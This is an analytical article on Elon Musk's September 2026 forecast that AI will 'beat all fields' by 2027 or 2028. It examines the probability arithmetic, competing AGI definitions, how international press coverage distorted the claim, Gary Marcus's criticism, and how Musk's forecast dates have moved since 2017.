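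A forecast about the number of robots doesn't rule out the widest scope. A few hundred robots that could outdo every surgeon and excavator would be enough to "beat" humans in those fields, years before factories had built a billion. But it would be odd for Musk to expect such machines by 2028 and not mention them when he had just spoken at length about both AI and robots. Robots would also have to improve very quickly, since buyers worldwide took only 6,000 full-size humanoids that could do more than pre-programmed movements in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026).

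The September reply was therefore most likely a looser version of the reply to Rauch, with the exception for atoms left out and "maybe 2028" added. On that reading, AI would have to beat the best archaeologists at reading texts, the analytical part of dating, planning and interpretation, but people would still do the digging. They might do it on AI's instructions, using a helmet camera and an earpiece. Whether that would count as beating humans at archaeology, or only at its desk work, depends on a definition that Musk did not give.

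### The cost of "all"

Forecasts about "all" of something are much riskier than they look. Suppose there are 20 fields and AI has a 95% chance of beating each one by the end of 2028. If the fields are independent, so that the result in one says nothing about the others, the chance of beating all 20 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A forecaster who is nearly sure about each field should then expect the overall forecast to fail. To be 95% sure of all 20, they would have to be about 99.7% sure of each.

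The chance of AI beating humans in all fields also depends on how many fields are counted, which is arbitrary. Duede and colleagues sorted research into 20 fields, while Castro-Torres and colleagues used 46. If AI has a 95% chance of beating humans in each of 46 fields, and the fields are independent, its chance of beating them in all 46 is about 9%. Splitting chemistry into organic and inorganic chemistry would lower that chance further without changing what AI can do, which is one sign that the fields shouldn't be treated as independent.

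Without that assumption, the probability that AI beats humans in all 20 fields could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. With a 5% chance of failure in each field, AI fails in one field on average, however the fields are related. The probability is 0 if AI always fails in exactly one field, with each field equally likely to be the one. It is 95% if AI can only succeed in all 20 fields or fail in all 20.

The truth is probably nearer the second case, because progress in different fields has common causes. The same general-purpose model writes software, translates Latin and reads medical scans, so a better model usually improves results in many fields at once. The leading models also depend on the same kinds of chips and the same supply of electricity. Musk made a similar prediction in 2024, conditional on the supply of both, according to Slashdot's *Musk Predicts AI Will Overtake Human Intelligence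 Next Year*. At the G20 meeting he warned of a "significant power shortfall" in 2027, citing an estimate of about 15 gigawatts, which could leave new AI hardware idle. A power shortage would slow progress in many fields, as would a weakness that all the models share, such as their tendency to make things up.

A simple model shows how much a common cause can matter. Suppose there is a 95% chance that general progress is fast and a 5% chance that it is slow. If it is fast, AI has a 99.5% chance of beating humans in each field. If it is slow, that chance is only 10%. The overall chance for each field is still about 95%, but the chance for all 20 is now about 86%, because AI's successes in different fields mostly occur together.

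Some fields have little data, some have strict regulators, and some have few tasks whose results a proof checker or software test can verify quickly. Physical work depends on robots, which better language models improve only indirectly. These differences matter because the chance that AI beats humans in every field can't exceed its chance in the hardest one. If AI has a 95% chance in each of 19 fields and a 10% chance in archaeology, which involves physical excavation, then its chance in all 20 is at most 10%, however closely the fields are related. Whether physical work counts could therefore change the forecast's probability more than any assumption about how the fields are related.

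### AGI, "smarter than any human" and "smarter than all humans combined"

Musk has made several other forecasts that are easy to confuse with the September reply. AGI is usually a less demanding standard than beating all fields. METR, a group that tests the abilities of AI models, summarises it as AI that matches or exceeds people across "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". An AI could meet that standard by only matching people in most fields and doing worse in a few, whereas to "beat all fields" it would have to do better than people in every one. Definitions of AGI vary, however. One from 1997, which METR also quotes, covered "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence, so it reached well beyond desk work. Marcus's definition, included in a table compiled by the think tank Brookings, requires resourcefulness and reliability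 "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", so matching people would again be enough.

The term AGI arose partly in reaction to chess computers. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, some researchers wanted to return to broadly capable machines after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, because they felt their colleagues had become too absorbed in single tasks. Musk's forecast requires both the mastery of chess computers, which he invokes by comparing AI to Stockfish, and the breadth of AGI, since it covers "all fields".

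"Smarter than any human" is a claim about a general trait. In April 2024 Musk expected AI to be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025, and Marcus treats the reply to Rauch as the same prediction with a later date. The two predictions are close, but an AI could be smarter than any one person and still lose to a different specialist in each field. A brilliant person who has never studied archaeology, for example, would lose to an ordinary archaeologist on most questions about an excavation. General comparisons are also difficult because ability varies from task to task. In Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton gives the example of a calculator, which is far better than people at arithmetic and far less capable at higher mathematics.

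"Smarter than all humans combined" is a claim about a total, but it is unclear what the total measures. In 2024 Musk spoke of the amount of "sentient compute". Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) similarly summarises the July interview as a forecast that AI computing power will exceed the sum of human intelligence. Computing power and intelligence are different quantities, and intelligence has no unit for adding it up. Combining many players also does not necessarily produce a better one. In 1999 Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who discussed the position online and voted on each move. A critic quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years* compared Musk's claim to saying that all mammals together are more intelligent than all humans, which is "possibly true but meaningless".

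A clearer version of the forecast would compare AI's total output with that of a whole field. Thousands of archaeologists work on different sites at the same time, so an AI that beat each of them individually might still produce less than the whole profession if there were too few chips to run enough copies. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 Musk predicted AI would do anything a person can do within a year or two, and would match what all people can do together about three years after that. His September reply makes sense as a version of the first prediction, with AI compared to specialists instead of people in general.

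### Published definitions that could make the claim testable

Researchers have proposed several definitions of human-level AI that are more precise than "beat all fields". The definitions differ mainly in which people AI is compared with and whether physical work counts.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | Scope | Closest reading of "beat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | at least the median skilled adult | wide range of non-physical tasks | better than the typical specialist |
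| *Levels of AGI*, "Superhuman" | every person | wide range of non-physical tasks | better than the best specialist |
| *A Definition of AGI* | a well-educated adult | ten cognitive abilities | none |
| High-level machine intelligence | human workers, on quality and cost | every task | full replacement |
| Full automation of labor | human workers, on quality and cost | every occupation | full replacement |

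Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), is the closest match to Musk's wording. It grades AI by performance and, separately, by generality. The lowest level of AI performance, "Emerging", is about that of an unskilled person. "Competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile of people who have the relevant skill, "Expert" AI the 90th and "Virtuoso" AI the 99th, while "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. The paper lists Stockfish, Musk's standard for software, as an example of superhuman performance at a narrow task.

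The top grades are further apart than they look. In a profession of 10,000 people, an AI at the 99th percentile would still have 100 people ahead of it, so Musk's forecast, on its most likely reading, would fail at that level. Anyone judging the forecast would also have to find the best specialists and persuade them to compete. Chess has a rating list that identifies its best players, but archaeology has nothing like it. The paper also leaves open which tasks a general system must master and what share of them is enough, and Musk's "all" raises the same question.

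*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and memory, each worth up to 10% of a total score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored a little under 60% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Marcus is a co-author, so at least one of Musk's critics has accepted a measurable standard.

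This definition would be a poor test of the September reply because it compares AI with a well-educated adult, not a specialist. An AI could score 100% and still be worse at archaeology than every working archaeologist. It could also read inscriptions better than all of them but score below 100% because it remembered nothing from last season's dig.

The strictest definitions come from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked when there would be high-level machine intelligence, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, much as Musk made an exception for "being human". The survey also asked about full automation of labor, which applies the same standard to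 whole occupations. Anything that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet respondents expected full automation of labor decades later. Since a small change of wording can shift experts' answers that much, Musk's forecast could mean very different things depending on how "beat" is defined, and he didn't define it.

Both survey terms include physical work, and both require machines to be cheaper than humans, a condition Musk did not mention. Both also concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them, and his September reply is probably about ability too.

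The definition used could determine whether Musk's forecast is judged correct at the end of 2028. Suppose an AI could read inscriptions, date finds, plan digs and interpret sites better than any living archaeologist, but could not do the digging. It would count as superhuman at those four tasks under *Levels of AGI*, which excludes physical work, but it would fall short of high-level machine intelligence. It would fulfil what Musk told Rauch, at least for archaeology. It would fulfil what he told Chollet only if the exception for shaping atoms still applied.

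## How the reply was reported and received

News outlets in India, Bangladesh, Russia, Poland and Uzbekistan reported the September reply, most of them within a day of Chollet's post. No large international news organisation appears to have carried the story. The journalists worked largely from one another's articles, and several changed Musk's claim when they translated or shortened it.

### Where the reports came from

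Most of the coverage goes back to two Indian news organisations, Firstpost and India Today. Jin listed Firstpost and Musk's X account as sources at the end of the iXBT article. Zamin, a news site in Uzbekistan, then took the story from iXBT and published it in several languages.

Mehta credited India Today for a single sentence but probably drew on it for more. Both reports say Chollet returned to his thread "nearly five years" later, though the gap was five years and four months and Chollet himself had written "more than 5 years". Two journalists could make that mistake independently, but both reports also cite protein structures, new materials and climate models as examples of AI in research, and both mention Walmart and FedEx but not AXA, the third company in Chollet's comparison. Prothom Alo (2026), a Bangladeshi newspaper, also credited India Today in its Bengali report.

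Chum credited no source, but the Polish article probably derives from the Russian one. Its quotation from Musk closely follows Jin's rewording, and it also includes the forecast of a billion robots, which came from a different conversation. Both articles name modelling and large datasets, but not machine learning, as the forces behind Chollet's forecast. Some of this may have come from Firstpost, and Chum had evidently also looked at X, since the article embeds Chollet's post.

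At least two more reports appeared in India, one in Hindi from Business Today and one in Marathi, Prahaar's *Elon Musk : 2028 पर्यंत AI मानवाला मागे टाकणार?* (2026). Chinese outlets seem not to have covered the reply, although they had covered Musk's forecasts earlier in the month. Sina's *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作 人类将无法与AI竞争软件开发* (2026), for example, reported on his G20 talk the day after he gave it.

### How the claim changed

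Musk wrote that AI "will beat all fields" by the end of 2027 "or maybe 2028, at the latest". Only Mehta printed his reply in the original English, and even that article had a milder headline.

| Report | Language | Wording, in English | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin, quotation | Russian | AI will surpass people in all fields by the end of next year or, at the latest, by 2028 | adds "people", drops "maybe" |
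| Chum, headline | Polish | AI will surpass people in everything by the end of 2027 | drops 2028 |
| Business Today | Hindi | AI will have human-like ability in nearly every field | "beat" becomes "match", "all" becomes "nearly every" |
| Mehta, headline | English | AI could master every field by 2028 | "will beat" becomes "could master" |
| Prothom Alo, opening | Bengali | AI will surpass people in all fields by the end of next year or, failing that, 2028 at the latest | adds "people", drops "maybe" |
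| Prahaar, headline | Marathi | Will AI overtake people by 2028? | a forecast becomes a question |

"Surpass people" is a fair reading of "beat", and probably the right one. But Jin and Chum put it in quotation marks or a quotation block, so Russian and Polish readers could not tell that Musk's own phrase was vaguer.

The changed dates affect when the forecast could fail. Musk's deadline was the end of 2028, but "by 2028" can also mean by the start of that year, nearly twelve months earlier. Anyone who remembers only Chum's headline would judge the forecast on 1 January 2028. The summaries also shortened the deadline. Jin gave Musk a year and a half, Chum between eleven and nineteen months, and Mehta two years, while Musk's own wording allowed a little over twenty-seven months.

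Business Today's version is a much safer forecast than Musk's. Matching people is easier than beating them, and "nearly every" allows for exceptions. Take the earlier example of 20 independent fields, with a 95% chance of success in each. The chance of success in all 20 is about 36%, but the chance of success in at least 19 is

0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.74

so permission to miss a single field doubles the odds of being right. Free Press Journal had softened the August forecast in the same way. Musk promised Rauch a superhuman level at "anything digital", and the newspaper's summary had AI matching or exceeding people in nearly all categories of digital work.

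Reporters also disagreed about how Musk had responded to Chollet's forecast. Jin wrote that he had confirmed it, while the teaser for Chum's article, on Telix.pl's *François Chollet* page, described him as criticising it. Both descriptions have some basis, since Musk accepted the direction of the forecast but rejected its pace. "Confirmed" is more misleading, because Musk was predicting a different event and, in Jin's own quotation, called the forecast too conservative.

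Chum made the most serious mistake about Chollet. He had predicted only that scientists would need computing, but the article ends by contrasting Musk's deadline with the decade or two "needed for full dominance of AI in science", as if Chollet had predicted dominance.

Mehta and Prothom Alo avoided this mistake. Crediting India Today for the distinction, Mehta wrote that Chollet's claim was less about AI replacing disciplines than about technology becoming embedded in research. Mehta called Musk's claim "much stronger" and pointed out that "beat" is open to interpretation. Prothom Alo wrote that Chollet expected AI to become an indispensable part of every science, and distinguished this from Musk's prediction that AI would surpass people. This is slightly inaccurate, since Chollet was writing about computing in general, but a Bengali reader would still have understood how the two forecasts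 differ.

### The billion robots

Zamin wrongly attributed Musk's forecast of a billion humanoid robots to Chollet. Musk made the forecast in an interview that CCTV Finance released on 23 September, according to Главком's Ukrainian report *Маск спрогнозував появу мільярда гуманоїдних роботів за 10 років*. He had also made it three weeks earlier, in his talk to the G20 meeting.

The error can be traced to two articles by Jin. At 09:10 Moscow time, iXBT published Jin's story about the interview, *Миллиард роботов в течение 10 лет, 100 миллиардов — через 20 лет* (2026). Half an hour later Jin published the article on the reply to Chollet, which ended with a sentence that began "He also predicted" and linked to the robot story. Zamin worked from this second article. The sentence follows a quotation signed by Musk, but the last paragraph before the quotation is about Chollet. A hurried editor,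 or translation software that handled the quotation separately, could easily have attributed the prediction to Chollet.

Chum at least got the speaker right, though not the occasion.

The mix-up adds a mention of a billion robots to the reply, which makes it look like a forecast about physical work. Nothing in Musk's text suggests that he was thinking about robots when he answered Chollet.

### Reactions to the reply

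Hardly any named researchers, investors or users are on record reacting to the reply itself. Jin, Chum, Mehta and Prothom Alo quote none. Mehta's article includes a summary in which "experts note" that a growing role for AI in research need not mean mastery of every discipline, but it names no expert, and the point may be the journalists' own.

People very probably answered Musk on X, as hundreds had answered his post to Rauch. The lack of press interest is unsurprising because this was his third such forecast in just over three weeks, it was one sentence long, and on the day most outlets picked it up they could write about 100 billion robots instead. The silence is therefore poor evidence that experts agreed with Musk or thought him not worth answering.

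In July the workplace analyst Josh Bersin disputed a similar forecast by Musk, that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. After reading Aristotle, Descartes, Kant and others, Bersin concluded that intelligence is mostly judgement, problem-solving and coping with uncertainty, and much less the recall of facts. His objection is weaker against the September reply, which doesn't mention intelligence. If a machine diagnosed illness more accurately than any doctor, it would beat doctors at diagnosis whether or not it counted as intelligent. But doctors also have to decide what to do when a diagnosis is uncertain, and an AI that couldn't do that would not have beaten them at medicine.

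### Gary Marcus's criticism of the August forecast

Marcus published the sharpest criticism on 2 September, almost three weeks before Musk replied to Chollet. It addressed Musk's forecast to Rauch and his prediction about robots, but much of it also applies to the reply.

Marcus began with a long quotation that he introduced as Musk's "bold new prediction", then apologised for having picked the wrong one. The quotation was Musk's forecast from April 2024, which Marcus considered the same prediction with an earlier date. He expected readers to find more such predictions "in two years (or two weeks)", with the dates moved again. Twenty days later, Musk wrote to Chollet and added "maybe 2028" to the deadline he had given Rauch.

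Most of the essay is about journalists. Marcus complained that they print chief executives' predictions without asking how the last ones turned out, and that they had done so for a decade with Musk's promises of driverless cars. His example was an article he had received that morning from The Information, a technology news site, on Musk's forecast of a billion humanoid robots, each five times as productive as a person. Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about the forecast. Brooks called it a "hallucination" and said that no humanoid robot in use was even 1% as productive as a human. The Information could have asked someone like Brooks too. Marcus credited the site with explaining why Musk wants to build the robots, but thought it should also have asked why he makes such forecasts. He said that journalists are often just as gentle with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis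 Hassabis.

The September coverage supports him to a fair degree. Jin mentioned none of Musk's earlier forecasts. Chum ended by saying that time would tell whether Musk was being optimistic or realistic. Prothom Alo listed what Musk had said in 2017 and in January 2026 but left out his April 2024 forecast, the one whose date had already passed. Mehta included it but described a timeline that "keeps shrinking", whereas Marcus thought the date kept being pushed back.

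Other journalists had done what Marcus asked. In April 2024 Fortune (2024) warned readers that Musk's forecasts are "often premature", especially when they concern products he is trying to sell. OKDIARIO's *Elon Musk, CEO de Tesla (55 años)*, a Spanish report on the G20 talk, cited his assurance in April 2025 that thousands of Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories that year. In July 2026 the company was still installing its first Optimus production lines. Главком compared the billion robots with the roughly 7,000 humanoids that industrial and professional buyers bought in 2025. Marcus himself praised Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, for challenging Musk in an interview, and Ronan Farrow of The New Yorker for challenging Altman. He complained that such cases are rare, and these few examples don't refute that.

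Marcus also accused Musk of self-interest, writing that the forecasts miss "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction". Musk does have a financial interest, but "invariably" may go too far for everything he says about the future, since he told the same G20 audience that a shortage of electricity could hold back AI chips in 2027.

A motive does not make a forecast false. It affects how much anyone should learn from the fact that Musk made it, which a form of Bayes' rule makes precise:

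odds after the forecast = odds before × (chance he would make it if it were true ÷ chance he would make it if it were false)

If Musk would predict superhuman AI by 2028 just as readily whether or not it was coming, the ratio of the two chances is 1, and his post isn't evidence either way. Someone who put the probability at 10% before reading the post should still put it at 10%. Lowering it to 5% because Musk profits from optimism would be a mistake. Marcus has a newsletter and a long public record of doubting such claims, so his doubt should be discounted in the same way, and his arguments should also be judged without relying on his authority.

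Marcus said he had offered Musk a million-dollar bet against both the 2024 and the 2026 forecasts, and that Musk had answered neither offer. An earlier article in Fortune (June 2022) offered Musk a $500,000 bet over his view that AGI would arrive by 2029, and accused him of having misled the public about how far away it was.

Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubts his own forecasts. A million dollars is about a millionth of the fortune he had in July 2026, so he had little to gain or lose. He may also not have seen the offers, or not have wanted to give a critic publicity. Still, according to OKDIARIO, he told the G20 meeting the day before Marcus's essay that he would put money on his forecast about robots. To accept Marcus's offer, he would also have had to agree on what counts as superhuman and who decides. He has left both questions open in his posts to Rauch and Chollet.

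## Musk's earlier forecasts and how their dates have moved

Musk made at least fifteen forecasts of when AI would overtake people between June 2017 and September 2026. Until 2024, the dates he gave mostly moved earlier. Since then, they have moved later by about a year each year, so he has kept predicting that AI will outdo any individual in roughly one to two years and humanity combined in about five.

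### The forecasts

Musk has forecast three different milestones, each with its own column in the table below: AI smarter than any one person, AI better than people in all fields, and AI that surpasses all of humanity combined. His AGI forecasts are in the first column because he defined AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human" in an April 2024 interview, which Futurism's *Smarter Than Elon* quotes from Reuters.

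Original records exist for several of the forecasts. Teslarati's *Musk predicts AI will be better than humans at everything in 2030* reproduces his tweets of June 2017. In April 2024 Musk spoke live on X with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the fund's podcast, In Good Company, carries the interview as *Elon Musk*. The World Economic Forum published a transcript of his January 2026 appearance at Davos, and there is a machine transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). The wording of other forecasts comes from press reports, including The Independent for 2020, Sato (2023) in The Verge for a New York conference, and Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025) for the All-In podcast.

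| Said | Words (paraphrased where there are no quotation marks) | Any one person | All fields | Humanity combined | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017, tweet | "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo" | – | 2030 to 2040 | – | open |
| July 2020, interview | "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | July 2025 | – | – | missed |
| May 2022, tweet | "surprised if we don't have AGI" by 2029 | 2029 | – | – | open |
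| November 2023, conference | "less than three years" from a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, new physics or new technology | November 2026, for one of three feats | – | – | arguable |
| April 2024, interview | "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | end of 2025 | – | about April 2029 | first missed, second open |
| October 2024, public remarks | anything a person can do within a year or two | – | October 2025 to October 2026 | late 2028 to late 2029 | first missed, second open |
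| December 2024, post on X | any single person by the end of 2025, perhaps all people by 2027 or 2028 | end of 2025 | – | 2027 or 2028 | first missed, second open |
| July 2025, launch of Grok 4 | "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously" | nearly there already | – | – | a claim about the present |
| September 2025, podcast | any individual by 2026, all humankind by 2030 | 2026 | – | 2030 | open |
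| January 2026, Davos | "by the end of this year", and "no later than next year" | end of 2026, or 2027 | – | 2030 or 2031 | open |
| June 2026, two remarks | "smarter than humans in every way" in a year or two; the sum of human intelligence in "4 or 5 years" | – | mid-2027 to mid-2028 | mid-2030 to mid-2031 | open |
| July 2026, interview | the sum of human intelligence in "around five years", with nothing left that AI can't do better | – | about 2031 | about July 2031 | open |
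| 31 August 2026, reply to Rauch | anything digital at a superhuman level | – | end of 2027, digital work only | – | open |
| September 2026, reply to Chollet | "beat all fields" | – | end of 2027, or 2028 | – | open |

An older forecast, which fits none of the columns, was about danger rather than ability. In November 2014 Musk wrote on the website Edge that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" with AI was within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon disappeared, but *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, preserves the text. Nothing of that kind happened in the next ten years, but a risk can be real without anything going wrong, so this doesn't settle whether he was right.

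The deadline for Musk's November 2023 forecast passed only days ago, and it is hard to judge whether the forecast came true. He joined three very different feats with "or", so any one of them is enough, and "invent new technology" is so broad that a generous judge could count the forecast as correct if AI had come up with any useful device or method.

Musk has also given a date for at least one physical field. In January 2026 he said on Peter Diamandis's podcast that robots would do the work of surgeons and outnumber them within three years (Fortune, 2026). That puts the deadline in January 2029, within weeks of the last deadline in his September reply, so the date would almost fit if the reply covered physical work.

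### Whether the timeline is shrinking or slipping

Mehta and Marcus described this record in opposite ways in September 2026. Mehta wrote that Musk had "once again brought forward" his timeline, and listed the dates Musk gave in 2017, in 2024 and at Davos as the earlier steps. Marcus wrote that all Musk had done was "quietly push back the date, from 2025 to 2027".

Mehta's own figures contradict the claim that Musk's date keeps coming closer. Mehta is right that it moved closer at first. In 2017 Musk expected AI to do everything better than people between 2030 and 2040. By April 2024 he expected AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, which is five to fifteen years sooner, counting to the end of each year. But at Davos he gave a later date, the end of 2026 or 2027, and the September reply added another year to both Davos dates.

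Marcus starts in April 2024, so he leaves out the years in which it did. For the period he covers, the arithmetic supports him. From the end of 2025 to the end of 2027 is 24 months, and to the end of 2028 it is 36. Musk moved the date that far in the 29 months between April 2024 and September 2026:

24 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.8 and 36 ÷ 29 ≈ 1.2

At a ratio of 1, a forecast event gets no nearer as time passes. In April 2024, Musk's date was almost 21 months away. In September 2026, the earlier of his two dates was 15 months away and the later was 27 months away, an average of 21.

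This sum treats different milestones as one. Beating humans in all fields is probably harder than being smarter than any one person, so some of the extra time may be for the harder goal. Comparing only forecasts of the same or nearly the same milestone avoids most of this problem.

| Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Change in the date | Time between forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
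| Any one person | end of 2025 (April 2024) | end of 2026, or 2027 (January 2026) | 12 to 24 months later | 21 months |
| All fields, from 2017 | 2030 to 2040 (June 2017) | end of 2027, or 2028 (September 2026) | 2 to 13 years earlier | 111 months |
| All fields, from 2024 | October 2025 to October 2026 (October 2024) | end of 2027, or 2028 (September 2026) | 26 months later | 23 months |
| Humanity combined | about April 2029 (April 2024) | about July 2031 (July 2026) | 27 months later | 27 months |

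Musk's dates for all three milestones have moved later since 2024. The clearest case is the milestone for humanity combined, which he put five years away in both April 2024 and July 2026. His two forecasts for all fields since 2024 differ slightly, because in October 2024 he spoke of AI matching people rather than beating them. Mehta is right only about the comparison with 2017.

Between 2017 and 2024, Musk's forecast date moved earlier overall, but not steadily. In the summer of 2020 his date was already 2025. In May 2022 he told Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). He gave 2029 again in 2023, this time for "full" AGI, according to a Financial Times report excerpted on Slashdot. A year later he returned to 2025.

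The starting point therefore affects the result a good deal. Measured from July 2020, the predicted date has slipped by 29 to 41 months in 74 months, or about half a month per month. At that rate, Musk's forecast would be much too early, but the event would still be getting closer.

The figure of 36 months is also a little unfair to him, because it compares his best guess in 2024, "probably around the end of next year", with his outer limit in 2026, "2028, at the latest". Comparing his best guesses from the two years gives 24 months. His outer limits have moved too, however. At Davos, he said AI smarter than any human would arrive "no later than" 2027, and eight months later his limit was 2028, though for a harder milestone. He may not weigh such limits very carefully. In the Davos conversation, he also said that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within two years, maybe three, "three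 at the latest".

### What a constant wait implies

A forecaster whose event always stays the same distance away isn't necessarily a bad one. Suppose that AI needs a single unpredictable breakthrough, which has a 3.2% chance of arriving in any given month. The chance that it has still not arrived after 21 months is

0.968²¹ ≈ 0.5

so a sensible forecaster would say that it is as likely as not to come within 21 months. If those months pass without it, the sensible forecast is another 21 months. People who wait for a bus that keeps no timetable are in the same position.

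But Musk based his forecasts on steady growth, not unpredictable breakthroughs. In 2017 he dismissed 2060 as a "linear extrapolation" because "progress is exponential". In April 2024, in the quotation that Marcus reproduces, he said that the amount of AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months. Growth like that should bring a fixed goal steadily nearer.

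If the hardware grew tenfold each year, as he said, a 24-month delay implies that the goal needs about 100 times as much of it as he had thought. If it grew tenfold every nine months, the factor is about 460. Alternatively, growth may have been slower than he said, or the "many, many software breakthroughs" he also counted on may have contributed less than he expected. Musk hasn't said which of these explanations he believes. At Davos he gave the new dates without mentioning the old one.

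Musk's last words on stage gave the audience a reason to expect his dates to be too early. He said that, for quality of life, it is better to be "an optimist and wrong" than "a pessimist and right". He was talking about how to live, not how to forecast, but anyone who follows that advice will tend to predict events too soon.

### Whether the end-of-2025 forecast failed

Musk's later statements are the best evidence that his April 2024 forecast failed. On 22 January 2026, three weeks after the deadline, he told the Davos audience that AI smarter than any human "might" arrive by the end of that year. In June 2026, according to NDTV, he said that AI was already smarter than people "in some ways", but that AI smarter in every way was still up to a year or two away.

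In May 2024, Logan Kilpatrick of Google asked how long it would be until AGI, and Musk answered "Next year" (Gizmodo, 2025). By September 2025 he had already moved the date to 2026. That December he told xAI staff that the company might reach AGI in 2026, according to Gizmodo, which cited Business Insider.

Outside tests also suggest that AI did not meet the forecast for 2025. GPT-5, one of the strongest models of that year, fell far short of a well-educated adult on the test by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues. At the end of 2024, Marcus put ten challenges to the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, some that ordinary people could meet and some that only exceptional people could. In early September 2026 he thought that AI had met approximately none of them. He made that count before that autumn's results in mathematics, but those results came too late to count toward a forecast for 2025.

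The best defence of Musk depends on the word "one". Any one person knows only a subject or two well. By the end of 2025 the leading models could answer advanced questions in law, chemistry, medicine and dozens of other subjects, so they would have beaten any single person on an exam that covered enough of them. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that Musk said much the same about Grok 4 in July 2025, when he compared it with graduate students in all disciplines at once.

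Breadth of knowledge is a poor measure of intelligence, though, since a large encyclopaedia also covers more subjects than any person. Even when describing Grok 4, Musk claimed only that it was better than "almost all" graduate students, which leaves out some students and most of their professors. He did not defend his forecast on the grounds of breadth when the deadline passed.

Another defence is that the forecast was conditional. The Financial Times reported Musk's forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025 as long as electricity and hardware supply could keep up. Musk told Tangen that a chip shortage had held AI back in 2023, that voltage transformers were becoming the bottleneck in 2024, and that electricity would be the bottleneck in "a year or two". If a shortage had stopped progress, the forecast would not have been wrong, because its condition would not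 have been met.

The shortages seem to have come too late to excuse the missed forecast. Musk had said in 2024 that the chip shortage was easing. At Davos he called electricity the limiting factor for putting AI to use, but he expected the supply of chips to exceed the power available to run them "very soon, maybe even later this year", which was after the deadline. By July 2026 he thought power and cooling were a slightly tighter limit than chips. Fast-growing industries are always short of something, so a condition this loose could excuse almost any missed date.

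The forecast failed on any ordinary reading. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* reaches the same verdict with less confidence, because "smarter than any single human" has no agreed measure. That caution is reasonable, and Musk also said "my guess" and "probably". Someone who is right 70% of the time when saying "probably" will still be wrong three times in ten. The other missed dates in the table add less evidence than their number suggests, because most of them concern the same event and failed together.

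It is still uncertain how far off Musk's 2024 forecast was. When he announced on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, he implied that the forecast had been less than eleven months early, which would be a small error. But LeCun rejected the announcement, and Musk had already made a similar one. Early in 2026 he declared that "we have entered the Singularity", according to Electrek, but in June he was still waiting for AI that was smarter in every way.

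### The comparison with self-driving cars

Critics of Musk's AI forecasts often bring up his promises about self-driving cars, where the record is longer and the outcomes are clearer. In January 2016 he tweeted that in about two years a Tesla owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York (Fortune, 2022). In June 2017, according to Teslarati, Tesla planned a fully autonomous trip across the United States for later that year, but the trip did not take place.

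Musk then promised to launch a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025 with nobody in the cars. Keenable records that the service started that day with safety drivers on board. *How Elon Musk's Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality* (Wayt, 2025) lists robotaxis, robot manufacturing and AI models among that year's unkept promises. At Davos in January 2026, Musk called self-driving "essentially a solved problem" and expected Tesla's robotaxis to be "very, very widespread" in the United States by the end of the year. In late November, LeCun objected that there was still no car that drove itself in all conditions.

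These are good reasons to doubt Musk's dates. He had better information about Tesla's cars than almost anyone, yet his forecasts about them were always years too early. He has much less inside knowledge of Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models are ahead of his own.

The comparison has limits, however. A car has to handle rare situations in traffic, where a single mistake can kill, while a model working on a proof can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. Musk's promises about cars also depended on a single company, whereas his September forecast would come true if any laboratory built the AI. The record on cars is most relevant to fields like surgery, where excellent work on most days isn't good enough, and "all fields" includes these if physical work counts.

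Musk's projects have also arrived late, rather than never, more often than critics of his cars might suggest. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years behind schedule. An estimate of how late his next forecast will be depends heavily on which past delay one treats as typical. The promise of January 2016 was for about 24 months, and almost 131 months have now passed, more than five times as long. The AI forecast of April 2024 was for 21 months, and Musk thought it fulfilled after 31 or 32, about one and a half times as long.

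The end of 2027 is 15 months after Musk's September 2026 forecast. If that wait is stretched by the delay in self-driving, the date moves to 2033 or later. If it is stretched by the delay that Musk's own account implies, the date moves to August 2028, which is still within his final deadline. Each estimate is weak because it rests on a single example, and the second also depends on his claim that superintelligence is here.

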